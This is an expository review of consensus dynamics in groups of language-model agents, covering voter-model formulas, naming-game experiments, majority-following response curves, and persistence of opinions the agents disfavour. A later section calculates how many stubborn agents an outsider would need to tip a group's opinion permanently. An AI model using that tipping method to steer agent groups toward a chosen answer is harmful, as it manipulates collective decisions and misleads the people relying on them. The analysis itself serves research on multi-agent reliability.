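If two agents read nobody, there is no common core. Serrano, Klemm and colleagues (*Conservation laws for voter-like models on directed networks*, 2009) point out that such agents never change their state and so act much like zealots, which can keep even a finite network from reaching consensus. A designer could therefore create a zealot by accident by giving an agent no other agents' answers to read.

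For large random networks that do have a suitable core, Avena and colleagues proved a formula for the consensus time in 2023, on the assumption that no agent's number of links grows with the size of the network. In their 2025 paper, Avena and colleagues conjecture that the formula holds without that limit, and their simulations of networks with up to 3,000 agents support this. The average time is again the number of agents times the bracket from the complete-graph formula, with a factor $\vartheta$ that depends on the links:

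$$T\approx-\vartheta N\left[p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

The factor is simple when each agent reads as many others as read it. If $m_1$ is the mean of that number and $m_2$ the mean of its square,

$$\vartheta=\frac{1}{\,m_2/m_1^2-1+\sqrt{1-1/m_1}\,}.$$

If the earlier example keeps its link numbers but the links are one-way, $\vartheta$ is about 0.52. An even split among 1,000 agents then lasts about 360 rounds, close to the 350 from the formula of Sood and colleagues. The gap between one-way and two-way reading is much larger on sparse networks. If each of 1,000 agents reads three others chosen at random and has three readers, consensus from an even split takes about 850 rounds with one-way links and 1,390 with two-way links. Two-way links are slower because an agent often copies someone who has recently copied it, which leaves its answer unchanged.

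Removing return links does not always help a group agree. *Conservation laws* shows how one-way reading can block consensus, and *Voter model on a directed network* (2010) cites evidence that two-way exchange helps consensus emerge. A return link can join parts of a network that would otherwise never agree, although it slows agreement in a network that already has a common core.

The 2025 paper also shows that how the consensus time grows with the size of the network depends on how unevenly readers are distributed among the agents. The number of others each agent reads changes the time only by a constant factor. In one family of networks where a few agents have very large audiences (a power-law tail with exponent 1.5), a network with ten times as many agents takes only about 4.6 times as many rounds to reach consensus. Individual runs vary a great deal, and a few very slow ones pull the average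 above the median.

### Bounds for any connected graph

The formulas so far cover complete graphs and large random networks. For an arbitrary connected graph with two-way links, Cooper, Elsässer and colleagues proved an upper bound. It applies when $n$ agents start with $n$ different answers and update simultaneously, each keeping its own answer with probability 1/2. For large $n$, the average number of rounds to consensus is then at most some fixed multiple of

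$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}+\log^4 n}{1-\lambda_2}.$$

The effective number $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the same one Sood and colleagues found by approximation. The quantity $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of jump probabilities for a single trace. When the graph has a bottleneck that traces rarely cross, $\lambda_2$ is close to 1 and the bound is large.

Aldous bounds the effect of a bottleneck more directly, for networks where each pair of agents copies equally often in both directions. The bound uses the ratio of the copying between two camps of agents to the copying there would be between them in a complete graph. If this ratio is at least $\kappa$ for every way of dividing the agents into two camps, consensus in a large group takes at most about $1.4n/\kappa$ rounds. Cooper, Elsässer and colleagues describe a network with a severe bottleneck, in which two tightly knit groups,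 each with a quarter of the agents, are joined by a long chain of the remaining agents. Doubling the size of that network makes consensus take about eight times as long.

Neither bound gives a usable number for a debate among three to ten agents, because the first has an unspecified constant and the second holds only in the limit of many agents. An older bound by Aldous and Fill, quoted by Cooper, Elsässer and colleagues, applies to small groups. If every agent has $r$ neighbours, and splitting the graph in two requires cutting at least $s$ links, agents that take turns reach agreement in at most $rn^2/(4s)$ rounds on average. For a ring of ten, the bound is 25 rounds. The exact average is 16.5 rounds for that ring and 8.1 for a complete graph of ten.

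For groups this small, exact calculation is better than any bound. Ten agents choosing between two answers have only 1,024 possible states, so a computer can solve the equations for any interaction graph and either updating scheme. The same calculation gives the probability that all the agents agree on the wrong answer by round two or three, which is more useful than the average consensus time when the debate will stop long before that time.

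## Agents choosing between meaningless labels

Copying is unlikely to be neutral on questions with right answers, since a correct answer may be easier to argue for. Naming games avoid this problem because no label is better than another. In these games, agents repeatedly meet in pairs and name the same object. If random copying describes language models at all, it should describe them in this setting.

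### Agreement with nothing to agree about

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) ran the game in groups of 24 copies of one model, with ten letters of the alphabet as labels. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five meetings and asked it to maximise its own points, but didn't mention a group. The groups still agreed on a single letter. With three of the four models, this happened by about the fifteenth round. Groups of the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer.

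In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B repeated its first letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch, so these agents did not copy at random. When both agents in a mismatched pair switch, they swap letters and the group's totals stay the same. Agreement therefore has to come from how agents respond to a longer history.

The model was also not neutral between the letters once it had that longer history. With an empty memory, it chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference, so testing only an agent's first choice would have missed the bias. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q went back to Q 45% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to M 85% of the time, whereas a neutral agent would go back equally often in both cases. Averaged over the eight most likely histories before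 the third meeting, the model chose M 56% of the time, and M was the letter that its groups favoured.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that recognising the game doesn't tell an agent which label to choose. Every model they questioned also took the prompt to describe two players, not a group. The strategy the models called optimal, keeping the first label that worked, would have left different pairs using different labels.

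### A voter model with undecided agents

In the voter model, each agent holds exactly one answer, but a language model asked to pick a label has some probability of giving each one. The model in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) therefore gives each of $N$ agents a probability distribution over $K$ labels. One update works as follows.

1. Chance picks one agent as the speaker and another as the listener.
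2. The speaker draws a label at random from its own distribution and sends it.
3. The listener multiplies all its probabilities by $1-\alpha$ and adds $\alpha$ to the probability of the label it received. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is its adaptation rate.
4. The speaker and all the other agents stay as they were.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the listener is evenly undecided between two labels. Receiving one label raises that label's probability from 50% to 60%. The listener is then more likely to send that label when it later speaks, so one agent's arbitrary choice becomes evidence for the next. After enough exchanges, the whole group can agree on a label that no agent preferred at the start.

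If $\alpha=1$, the listener becomes certain of the label it receives. After every agent has listened at least once, each holds a single label, and the process is then exactly the voter model on a complete graph. Each label wins with probability equal to its average probability at the start, which is $1/K$ when all the agents begin undecided.

The group's average probability for a label is a martingale for smaller values of $\alpha$ too, because the speaker and the listener are equally likely to be any agent, so the message and the belief it partly replaces have the same average. But when $\alpha$ is below 1, an undecided agent never becomes completely certain, so the group cannot reach exact consensus in finite time. Tanaka proves absorption only for $\alpha=1$ and treats agreement at lower values as a simulation result.

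A standard argument fills most of this gap. A bounded martingale converges, and this one can converge only where nearly every message repeats what its listener already believes. The group therefore approaches agreement on one label, and each label's chance of being chosen still equals its average initial probability.

To find the speed, Tanaka follows the polarisation $U$, the sum of the squares of the group's average probabilities. It is $1/K$ when the group is evenly undecided and 1 when everyone is certain of the same label. Each message moves the group's average by $\alpha/N$ times the gap between the message and the listener's belief. These movements cancel on average, but random movements still raise the average square, by an amount equal to their variance. If all the agents hold similar beliefs and each message contains $m$ labels drawn independently, the expected rise per update is

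$$\frac{\alpha^2}{mN^2}(1-U).$$

Sending more labels averages out some of the luck, hence the $m$ in the denominator. From an even start, the polarisation after $t$ updates is then about

$$U(t)=1-\left(1-\frac1K\right)e^{-\alpha^2t/(mN^2)}.$$

Early polarisation per update should therefore shrink as $1/N^2$, and the time to reach a given level of agreement should grow as $N^2$ single updates, or $N$ rounds, as in the voter model. The formula's constant is less reliable, because agents that copy outright do not hold similar beliefs. At $\alpha=1$, the group's polarisation rises about twice as fast as the formula implies.

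### Tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

Tanaka tested these predictions on groups of 2 to 32 agents choosing between three nonsense five-letter strings. The agents received no reward. Each agent's prompt contained the last ten labels it had received, and only listeners added to their memories. A group counted as having agreed when its polarisation reached 0.9, meaning about 95% of its answers were the same label.

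For both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the time to agreement, counted in single updates, grew roughly as $N^2$, and early polarisation fell roughly as $1/N^2$. One value of $\alpha$ per model fit the curves for every group size $N$. In a separate test, four GPT-4o agents chose between ten labels and sent $m$ of them at a time, with $m$ between one and four. Early polarisation fell roughly as $1/m$, as predicted.

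These tests support the shape of the curves more than their speed. Tanaka fitted $\alpha$ to the same polarisation curves that the model then described, and nobody has yet measured $\alpha$ on a single agent and used it to forecast a group. Each point also comes from only five runs.

Every run stopped after 30 rounds, and the agreement times come only from runs that finished above the threshold. Under pure copying, 32 agents split evenly among three labels would take about 26 rounds on average to agree completely, with wide variation. The 30-round limit could therefore exclude many of the slowest runs and make the largest groups appear to agree faster than they do.

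### How a small pull takes over as the group grows

Suppose now that one of two labels has a slight advantage. Tanaka represents this with a number $h$, which multiplies the odds of a speaker sending the favoured label by $e^h$. With $h=0.02$, an evenly undecided speaker sends it 50.5% of the time. From an even start, the favoured label wins with a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-mNh/\alpha}}.$$

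The exponent measures the strength of the pull relative to random fluctuations. In a larger group, each message moves the average less, so the fluctuations cancel out while the pull accumulates. Slower adaptation has the same effect, so the favoured label is more likely to win when agents are slow to change their minds.

This formula again assumes that agents hold similar beliefs, but copying makes some agents nearly certain, and a slight tilt barely changes what those agents say. Allowing for this multiplies the exponent by about $1-\alpha$ when each message holds one label. The figures below use $h=0.02$, $\alpha=0.2$ and $m=1$.

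| Agents | Favoured label wins, by Tanaka's formula | Allowing for unequal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 56% |
| 10 | 73% | 69% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Tanaka found this shift from chance to bias with GPT-4o agents choosing between the labels Dog and Cat. The winner varied from run to run in groups of eight agents, but Cat won consistently in groups of 800. By the formula, a bias that gave Cat a 51% chance of winning among eight agents would give it about a 98% chance among 800, so the smaller groups could easily have looked neutral.

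Other models show the same shift, but at very different group sizes. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied eleven pairs of words in the rewarded version of the game. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five meetings. They simulated groups by drawing each agent's choices from these probabilities, and the results closely matched those from groups of live agents in checks. Nearly every combination of model and word pair had a threshold group size above which the same word always won. The threshold was two agents for Llama 3.1 70B on one pair and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B on another.

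GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of GPT-4o agents ended on "African" more often. The share of runs that did so rose with group size, from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% across four increasing sizes.

The direction of the pull was harder to predict than its growth. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Tanaka's formula cannot produce this reversal, because $h$ always favours the same label. In the experiments, the pull depended on what agents had already seen, so predicting it requires measuring their choices after many different histories. With two words and five meetings, there were few enough histories for Flint and colleagues to check them all, but a free-text debate has far too many.

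Their records also show that unanimity is not always an absorbing state. When Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", consensus on either word was unstable in large groups, which became steadily less likely to agree. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already seen groups of the same model abandon agreement on a weaker label for a stronger one, with no agent assigned to push for the change.

### When some agents have more influence

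The groups so far contained copies of a single model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, usually with eight agents of each. They gave each model its own nonsense label and filled its agents' memories with 20 copies of that label, so the models in every group began in disagreement. The agents then exchanged labels for up to 60 rounds.

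With equal weights, each label would have won a third of the time. Instead, in all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's label least often. In the Gemma 4 family, the largest model's label won 78% of 108 runs. The researchers also ran contests between 12 agents of a larger model and 12 of a smaller one, with 48 runs each:

| Larger model | Smaller model | Larger model's label wins |
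|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

When three models were nearly the same size but came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, much closer to chance. Differences in capability seem to matter more than which company made the model.

The equal-weight prediction fails here even though the graph is complete and the labels are meaningless. Agents with equal degree have equal weight only if they are equally ready to copy. The voter model would match the Claude result if each Opus agent had about 4.3 times the weight of a Haiku agent.

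If a group keeps the same mix of models, unequal weights give the same winning chances at any group size, whereas the effect of a pull towards a label grows with the number of agents. In Gemma 4 groups of 3 to 24 agents, the large model's success rate did not rise steadily with group size. This favours unequal weights, but with 36 runs per setting, each rate has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

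Weights alone do not describe how the stronger models behave, however. Minegishi and colleagues compared the labels in each agent's memory with the label it sent. They summarised the relation by an assertion strength $w$. If a share $s$ of the memory consists of one of two labels, the agent sends that label with probability

$$s+w\,s(1-s)(2s-1).$$

At $w=0$, the agent sends labels in proportion to its memory, as random copying would require. At higher values, it sends the majority label more often than that label's share of its memory. If 60% of the memory is one label, an agent with the smallest Gemma model's estimated $w$ of 2.52 sends that label 72% of the time. With the largest Gemma model's 3.44, it does so 77% of the time. Larger models had higher values in all three families for which the researchers estimated $w$. A large model can therefore keep sending its own label while labels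 from other agents slowly enter its memory.

The estimates come from the same runs whose winners they explain, so they show that the account is consistent but not that it can predict the winner in a new group. Minegishi and colleagues leave open whether assertion strength can be measured before a group runs.

Flint Ashery and colleagues placed committed agents, the naming game's version of zealots, in groups that had already agreed on one of two letters. The committed agents always gave the other letter. The share of them needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had agreed on.

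The voter model has no such threshold, since extra committed agents only speed up a takeover that one alone would achieve. If half of a group of 24 were committed, random copying would almost certainly convert the rest within 30 rounds, the period used to judge most of the models. The Llama 2 agents that needed a committed share of 67% were far more resistant than random copying predicts. At the other extreme, a single committed agent can overturn a unanimous choice when the group has settled on a label that its members are inclined to leave.

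### Agreement times across experiments

Tanaka's $N^2$ result matches the voter model, but in other naming games the time to agreement has grown more slowly with $N$. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker offers a word from its list, and the listener accepts or refuses it. If the listener accepts, both agents discard every other word. If the listener refuses a word that is new to it, it adds that word to its list. In the classical game, a listener accepts any word already on its list and refuses all others, and agreement takes about $N^{1.5}$ updates.

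The researchers let a language model decide instead. They measured $\pi$, the probability that it accepted a word already on its list, and $\phi$, the probability that it accepted a new one. When only two words remain, their equations for a large group show that the more common word gains ground if

$$3\pi-2\phi-1>0.$$

The left side equals 2 in the classical game, so whichever word is ahead tends to increase its lead. If a listener accepts everything, both probabilities are 1 and the left side is zero. The game then resembles the voter model, in which a lead brings no further advantage.

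Llama 3.1 8B accepted more new words as the researchers raised its temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. The time $N$ agents took to agree grew roughly as $N^{1.3}$ at low temperature and $N^{2.0}$ at the highest. These exponents describe groups of only 50 to 150 agents. The prompt's wording may also have affected the exponents, because the researchers asked whether to add the offered word to the list, but a "yes" erased the rest of the list.

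| Setting | Group sizes | Single updates to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Voter model, complete graph | Large | $N^2$ |
| Tanaka | 2–32 | Close to $N^2$ |
| De Nobili and colleagues | 50–150 | About $N^{1.3}$ to $N^{2.0}$ |
| Minegishi and colleagues | 3–24 | About $N^{1.3}$ to $N^{1.4}$ |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Up to 200 | Close to $N$ |

The last row follows because Flint Ashery and colleagues found that larger groups took about as many rounds to agree as smaller ones. Flint and colleagues likewise found that, above the threshold size, the typical number of rounds no longer changed with group size.

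Exaggerating the majority may explain the slower growth, because a label that gets ahead by chance then keeps gaining. It does not explain why Tanaka and Minegishi et al. obtained different exponents from nearly the same game. Their starting conditions may account for some of the difference. Tanaka's agents began with empty memories, whereas the agents in the mixed groups first had to overwrite 20 copies of their own label. Overwriting them takes a similar number of rounds whatever the group's size, so the total time grows less steeply with size.

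The difference between the exponents has a large effect on forecasts. Going from 3 agents to 24 multiplies $N^2$ by 64, but the mixed groups needed only 14 to 19 times as many updates. A forecast based on random copying would have greatly overestimated how long those larger groups took to agree.

### What the labels can reveal about error

If an experimenter secretly declared one of three meaningless labels correct, a neutral group would still become unanimous, and it would be wrong two times in three. That is no better than a random guess, however many agents took part. The naming games show that language models can become unanimous just by exchanging answers, so unanimity after a debate is not in itself evidence that the agents have worked anything out.

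The mixed groups suggest how unequal influence might change the error rate. Suppose a strong model is wrong on 10% of questions and a weak one on 40%, and all copies of a model give the same answer. In a group with equal numbers of each, random copying with equal weights would produce a wrong consensus 25% of the time. With the weights implied by the Claude contest, the rate would fall to about 16%. But on questions where only the strong model is wrong, the chance of a wrong consensus would rise from 50% to 81%.

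This calculation assumes that the influence agents have when choosing nonsense labels carries over to real questions, which Minegishi and colleagues did not test. Their agents exchanged single labels and had no reasons to offer. In a debate, a weaker model with a correct argument might persuade a stronger one. Minegishi and colleagues cite work in which agents with the correct answer had the most influence.

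A game without a right answer also provides no data on how often agents start out wrong, or on whether the pull on a given question is towards the right answer. Not knowing the pull's direction matters more as groups grow, because even a slight pull then decides whether the group agrees on the right answer or a wrong one.

*Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a later version of Tanaka's study, has agents choose between municipal budget plans, which is closer to a real decision than choosing between meaningless labels. Several of the plans are defensible, so no choice counts as an error here either.

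## Following the majority instead of copying one peer

Debating agents usually see the whole group's answers rather than one peer's label at a time. An experimenter can measure how they respond by showing an agent a list of peers' opinions, varying the split, and recording how often the agent picks each side. The resulting curve is S-shaped for most language models, whereas the voter model's is straight. This difference affects which answer wins, whether unanimity lasts, and what happens after someone pushes a group toward one side.

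### The measured curve

Suppose each agent in a group holds one of two opinions, and let $m$ be the share who hold the first minus the share who hold the second. Then $m$ is 0 for an even split, 0.4 when 70% hold the first opinion, and 1 or $-1$ when the group is unanimous. An agent that copies a random peer adopts the first opinion with probability $(1+m)/2$.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured the curve with a procedure close to the voter model on a complete graph. At each step, they picked one agent at random and showed it every other agent's opinion, listed under random names. The agent then chose which opinion to support. It had no memory and did not see its own current opinion or anyone's reasons. The opinions were the letters k and z, which the researchers kept swapping to cancel any preference for one letter.

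In groups of 50, nine of the ten models followed an S-shaped curve with one adjustable number. The tenth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, tended to go against small majorities.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with 100 pairs of real opinions. Most were political or social, but a few were as harmless as pizza and pasta. They tested nine models, again mostly in groups of 50. Nearly all the combinations of model and opinion pair fit the formula

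$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\right\}.$$

Since tanh rises from −1 to 1, $P$ rises from 0 to 1. $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ is the systematic pull towards the first opinion, measured on the same scale as $m$. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when $m=-h$, so with $h=0.2$ this happens when only 40% support the first opinion.

The table gives the probability that an agent picks an opinion when $h=0$.

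| Share of peers who hold it | Random copying | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 75% | 75% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

No value of $\beta$ reproduces the voter model. With $\beta=1$, the curve matches the voter model's near an even split, but an agent disagrees with a unanimous group 12% of the time, which never happens in the voter model.

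The curves kept their S shape under five wordings of the prompt, but $\beta$ and $h$ changed somewhat. They therefore describe a model answering a particular question under a particular prompt, and a forecaster would have to measure them again for each new set-up. De Marzo and colleagues ran the newer models with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so the curves may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

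Leaving out an agent's own opinion is a bigger departure from real debate. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, addressed this by measuring separate curves for agents deciding whether to adopt a claim and agents deciding whether to keep one. The claims were forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston, and the prompt stated how many of ten peers had accepted the forecast. Their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, again had an S-shaped adoption curve, but its position varied greatly with the prompt. An agent became more likely than not to adopt a plausible forecast when three peers described as experts had accepted it, or about nine described as unreliable. Agents described as highly sceptical never adopted a forecast, however many peers had accepted it.

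### Group size and model strength

In the 2025 study, majority-following weakened as groups grew. It became too weak to bring the whole group to agreement in a reasonable time at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. To check whether the models were miscounting long lists, the researchers asked them which of two letters appeared more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly followed majorities, yet answered correctly 80% of the time on nearly balanced lists of 501 letters. De Marzo and colleagues concluded that the social framing of the task, not poor counting, caused the weakening.

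Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement on six models in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* and reached a different conclusion. When 75% of the group supported an opinion, the models followed it at every group size. Only slim majorities lost their influence in long lists, and GPT-4o no longer showed this decline when Itkin added the tally of opinions to its prompt.

Itkin attributes the decline to misreading, but in a control test that asked only which opinion was more common, GPT-4o did not get worse as the list grew. The model may be able to find a slim majority when told to look for one, but track the numbers less closely when asked for its own choice. Both sets of counting results fit this explanation.

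Either way, the decline seems to occur mainly in older models. Itkin found no decline in Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek's chat model. In the 2026 opinion study, majority-following held steady or grew slightly as groups went from 20 agents to 500, while the pull towards the favoured opinion tended to shrink. A designer therefore cannot count on a large group to weaken peer pressure.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether stronger models follow majorities more. Both studies by De Marzo's group found that they generally do, although when the 2026 study compared models within the same family, the effect was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In its experiments, populations of 13 models chose among 48 new songs, and each agent read the lyrics of four songs before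 recommending any. Agents that could also see how often earlier agents had recommended each song made different recommendations from agents that saw no counts. This difference was 2.4 times as large for non-reasoning models as for reasoning models, and 3.2 times as large when the songs were also listed in order of popularity. It was smaller for models with higher scores on a general benchmark.

The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. An agent choosing between k and z can base its choice only on its peers' answers, so a capable model that reads the prompt closely will follow them. An agent judging lyrics can also use the lyrics themselves, and a capable model may make better use of them. If so, a response curve measured on arbitrary letters would overstate how readily a capable model follows its peers on a question it can work out.

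### The starting split

The S shape has a large effect on which opinion wins. Count the first opinion as 1 and the second as −1. An agent that updates will hold an opinion with an average value of $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$, and it replaces an opinion whose average value was $m$. One round therefore moves the group at an average rate of

$$\tanh[\beta(m+h)]-m.$$

Under neutral copying, the corresponding quantity is always zero, so the group's opinion shifts only by chance. When agents follow the majority with $h=0$ and $\beta$ above 1, whichever opinion is ahead tends to gain until nearly everyone holds it. If $\beta$ is below 1, any lead shrinks and the group stays close to an even split.

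Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold one opinion and 20 hold the other. Under random copying, the majority opinion wins 60% of the time. With $\beta=2$ and no bias, it wins about 92% of the time, and in a group of 500 with the same 60–40 split, it would almost always win.

Bias moves the tipping point away from an even split. With $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$, the average movement changes direction at about $m=-0.2$, where 40% of agents hold the favoured opinion. That opinion tends to win if it starts with more support than this and to lose if it starts with less, although chance still decides the outcome close to the threshold.

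De Marzo and colleagues observed this pattern in Gemma 3 27B, with agents choosing between "gender self-identification", which the model's groups favoured, and "biological sex classification". The researchers ran 25 groups of 50 agents from each of seven starting splits. The table compares three of the results with two predictions of how often self-identification should win. The first prediction assumes random copying alone. The second adds a constant pull towards self-identification, strong enough for it to win in 95% of the groups that start evenly divided.

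| Starting $m$ | Initial support for self-identification | Neutral copying | Copying with a pull | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 95% | Self-identification wins consistently |
| −0.4 | 30% | 30% | 83% | Some runs go each way |
| −0.8 | 10% | 10% | 45% | Biological sex wins in virtually all runs |

The 25 runs that started evenly split rule out neutral copying, which would send them all to the same opinion less than once in ten million attempts. The 25 that started at −0.8 are only weak evidence against it, because under neutral copying an opinion with 10% support would lose all of them about 7% of the time. But they do rule out the pull as a full explanation. A pull strong enough to win nearly every even contest should also have won almost half of the runs that started with 10% support, so only a threshold accounts for both results.

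The exact position of the threshold is less certain, because De Marzo and colleagues say the mixed outcomes begin at −0.4 in one place and at about −0.6 in another. The threshold also isn't universal. Gemma groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up favouring renewables, and Llama 3.1 8B moved towards self-identification from every starting split.

### Unanimity that can break

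In the voter model, a unanimous group stays unanimous, but with the measured curve, an agent facing a unanimous group can still give a different answer. For $\beta=2$ and $h=0$, the chance of this is $1/(1+e^4)$, or about 2%.

In a group of 50, a 2% chance means nearly one departure per round. Most dissenters soon rejoin, but the group would be unanimous only about 37% of the time. Three agents who all update at once would break unanimity in about 5% of rounds and would have a roughly even chance of staying unanimous for twelve rounds.

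De Marzo and colleagues worked out how strong majority-following must be for a group to reach full agreement readily. The probability of leaving a unanimous group is roughly $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of $N$ loses about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ members per round. This equals one when

$$\beta=\tfrac12\ln N,$$

which is also the crossover they derived from the size of the group's random fluctuations. It is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above this value, the number of rounds to full agreement grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, because everyone has to fall into line at once by a rare accident.

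A lasting majority needs only $\beta>1$, so a group can strongly favor one answer indefinitely without ever settling into unanimity. Itkin measured a steady $\beta$ of about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model. Agents running that model should therefore keep a clear majority in a group of any size, but they should struggle to stay unanimous in groups of more than about 45.

The models in the 2025 study differed as the theory predicts. Starting from an even split, groups of 50 running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement within ten rounds in all 20 runs. With random copying, this would happen in only about 7% of runs. Groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo, which follow the majority less strongly, never reached full agreement in that time. The voter model would have overestimated the time to agreement for the first two models and underestimated it for the other two.

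### How a group can hold an opinion its members disfavour

A group can stay with the answer its members are biased against if enough of them start with it, but only when the bias is below a critical value. That value can be calculated from the response curve in three steps.

1. The group is in balance when one round produces no average movement, so $m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$.
2. A balance lasts if small disturbances die out. This requires the slope of the right-hand side, $\beta(1-m^2)$, to be less than 1. As the bias grows, the lasting balance on the disfavoured side and the tipping point move towards each other. They meet and vanish when the slope is exactly 1, which gives $|m|=\sqrt{1-1/\beta}$.
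3. Putting this value into the first equation and solving for the bias gives

$$h_c=\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta}-\frac1\beta\,\operatorname{arctanh}\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta}.$$

For $\beta=2$, the square root is 0.707 and its arctanh is 0.881, so $h_c=0.707-0.441$, or about 0.27. The disfavoured opinion can persist if $|h|$ is below this value, but above it the group returns to the favoured opinion from any starting point.

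The last column of the next table shows how strongly an agent can prefer one opinion while its group stays stuck on the other.

| $\beta$ | Critical bias $h_c$ | Chance that an agent picks the favoured opinion in an evenly split group, at $h_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

Testing agents alone or in evenly split groups could therefore give false reassurance. With $\beta=3$, agents could choose the favoured side nine times in ten when the group is evenly split and still hold the opposite view for a very long time.

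A finite group eventually leaves the disfavoured opinion, when enough agents happen to hold the favoured one at the same time. Suppose all agents start with the disfavoured opinion and update one at a time, with $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$. The average time until most agents hold the favoured opinion is as follows.

| Agents | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 82 |
| 50 | About 45,000 |

Even with three agents, the wait is longer than most debates last. In a short debate, a small group could therefore look permanently stuck on an answer that it would eventually leave.

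To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random opinion pairs for each of the nine models and started ten groups per pair with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. Groups tended to stay there when the fitted bias was below the critical value and to switch to the favoured side when it was above. This is a stronger test than most of the naming-game tests because it uses the individual agents' curve to predict how a whole group will behave from a new starting point. More than 60% of the opinion pairs were below the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. These percentages depend on the prompt, since a change of wording can move a pair across the boundary.

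### Stubborn agents who leave again

An outsider could exploit the threshold by adding agents that never change their opinion and later withdrawing them. De Marzo and colleagues calculate how many it would take. Let $z$ be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let $s$ be 1 or −1 according to the side they support. The balance for the combined group is then

$$m_{\text{tot}}=\tanh[\beta(m_{\text{tot}}+h)]+z(s-m_{\text{tot}}),$$

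where $m_{\text{tot}}$ counts everybody. The group tips when $z$ is just large enough for its current balance to disappear.

If 50 ordinary agents with $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$ nearly all hold the favoured opinion, then by this equation 15 stubborn agents with the other opinion would tip the group to their side. The group would keep that opinion after the stubborn agents left, because the bias $h$ is below the critical value of 0.27. Six stubborn agents on the favoured side could then bring it back.

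In the experiments, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 Gemma agents from supporting gender self-identification to supporting biological sex classification, and the group kept that opinion after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents moved the group away from renewables, but it returned to them once the stubborn agents left. Across models and opinion pairs, the observed tipping points clustered around the calculated ones, and in some cases stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it.

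The energy result counts against random copying. In the voter model, once stubborn agents convert a whole group of copiers, the group stays converted whatever the subject. The model therefore also predicts the lasting conversion on gender, but it cannot explain how the energy group recovered. It also predicts that a single stubborn agent will eventually convert the whole group, whereas here a majority facing too few stubborn agents stays almost untouched for a very long time.

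Banerjee and Moghaddas tested the same effect in networks of 30 agents, using their separate curves for adopting and keeping a claim. They raised the number of permanent believers step by step and then lowered it to zero. Groups that had accepted a forecast kept it after the permanent believers were gone. Starting a consensus took more pressure than keeping one, and the difference was largest for the least plausible forecasts. Their agents were small models with prompts that made them receptive to peers, and the peers who did not support the forecast expressed no view, whereas in a debate they would be arguing for something else.

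### Sampling temperature and mixed models

In theory, a model's sampling temperature should strongly affect how much it follows the majority. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds of one word over another to the power $1/T$. A model that chooses an answer 60% of the time at temperature 1 would choose it 69% of the time at 0.5 and 88% at 0.2. On this reasoning, $\beta$ should double whenever the temperature halves.

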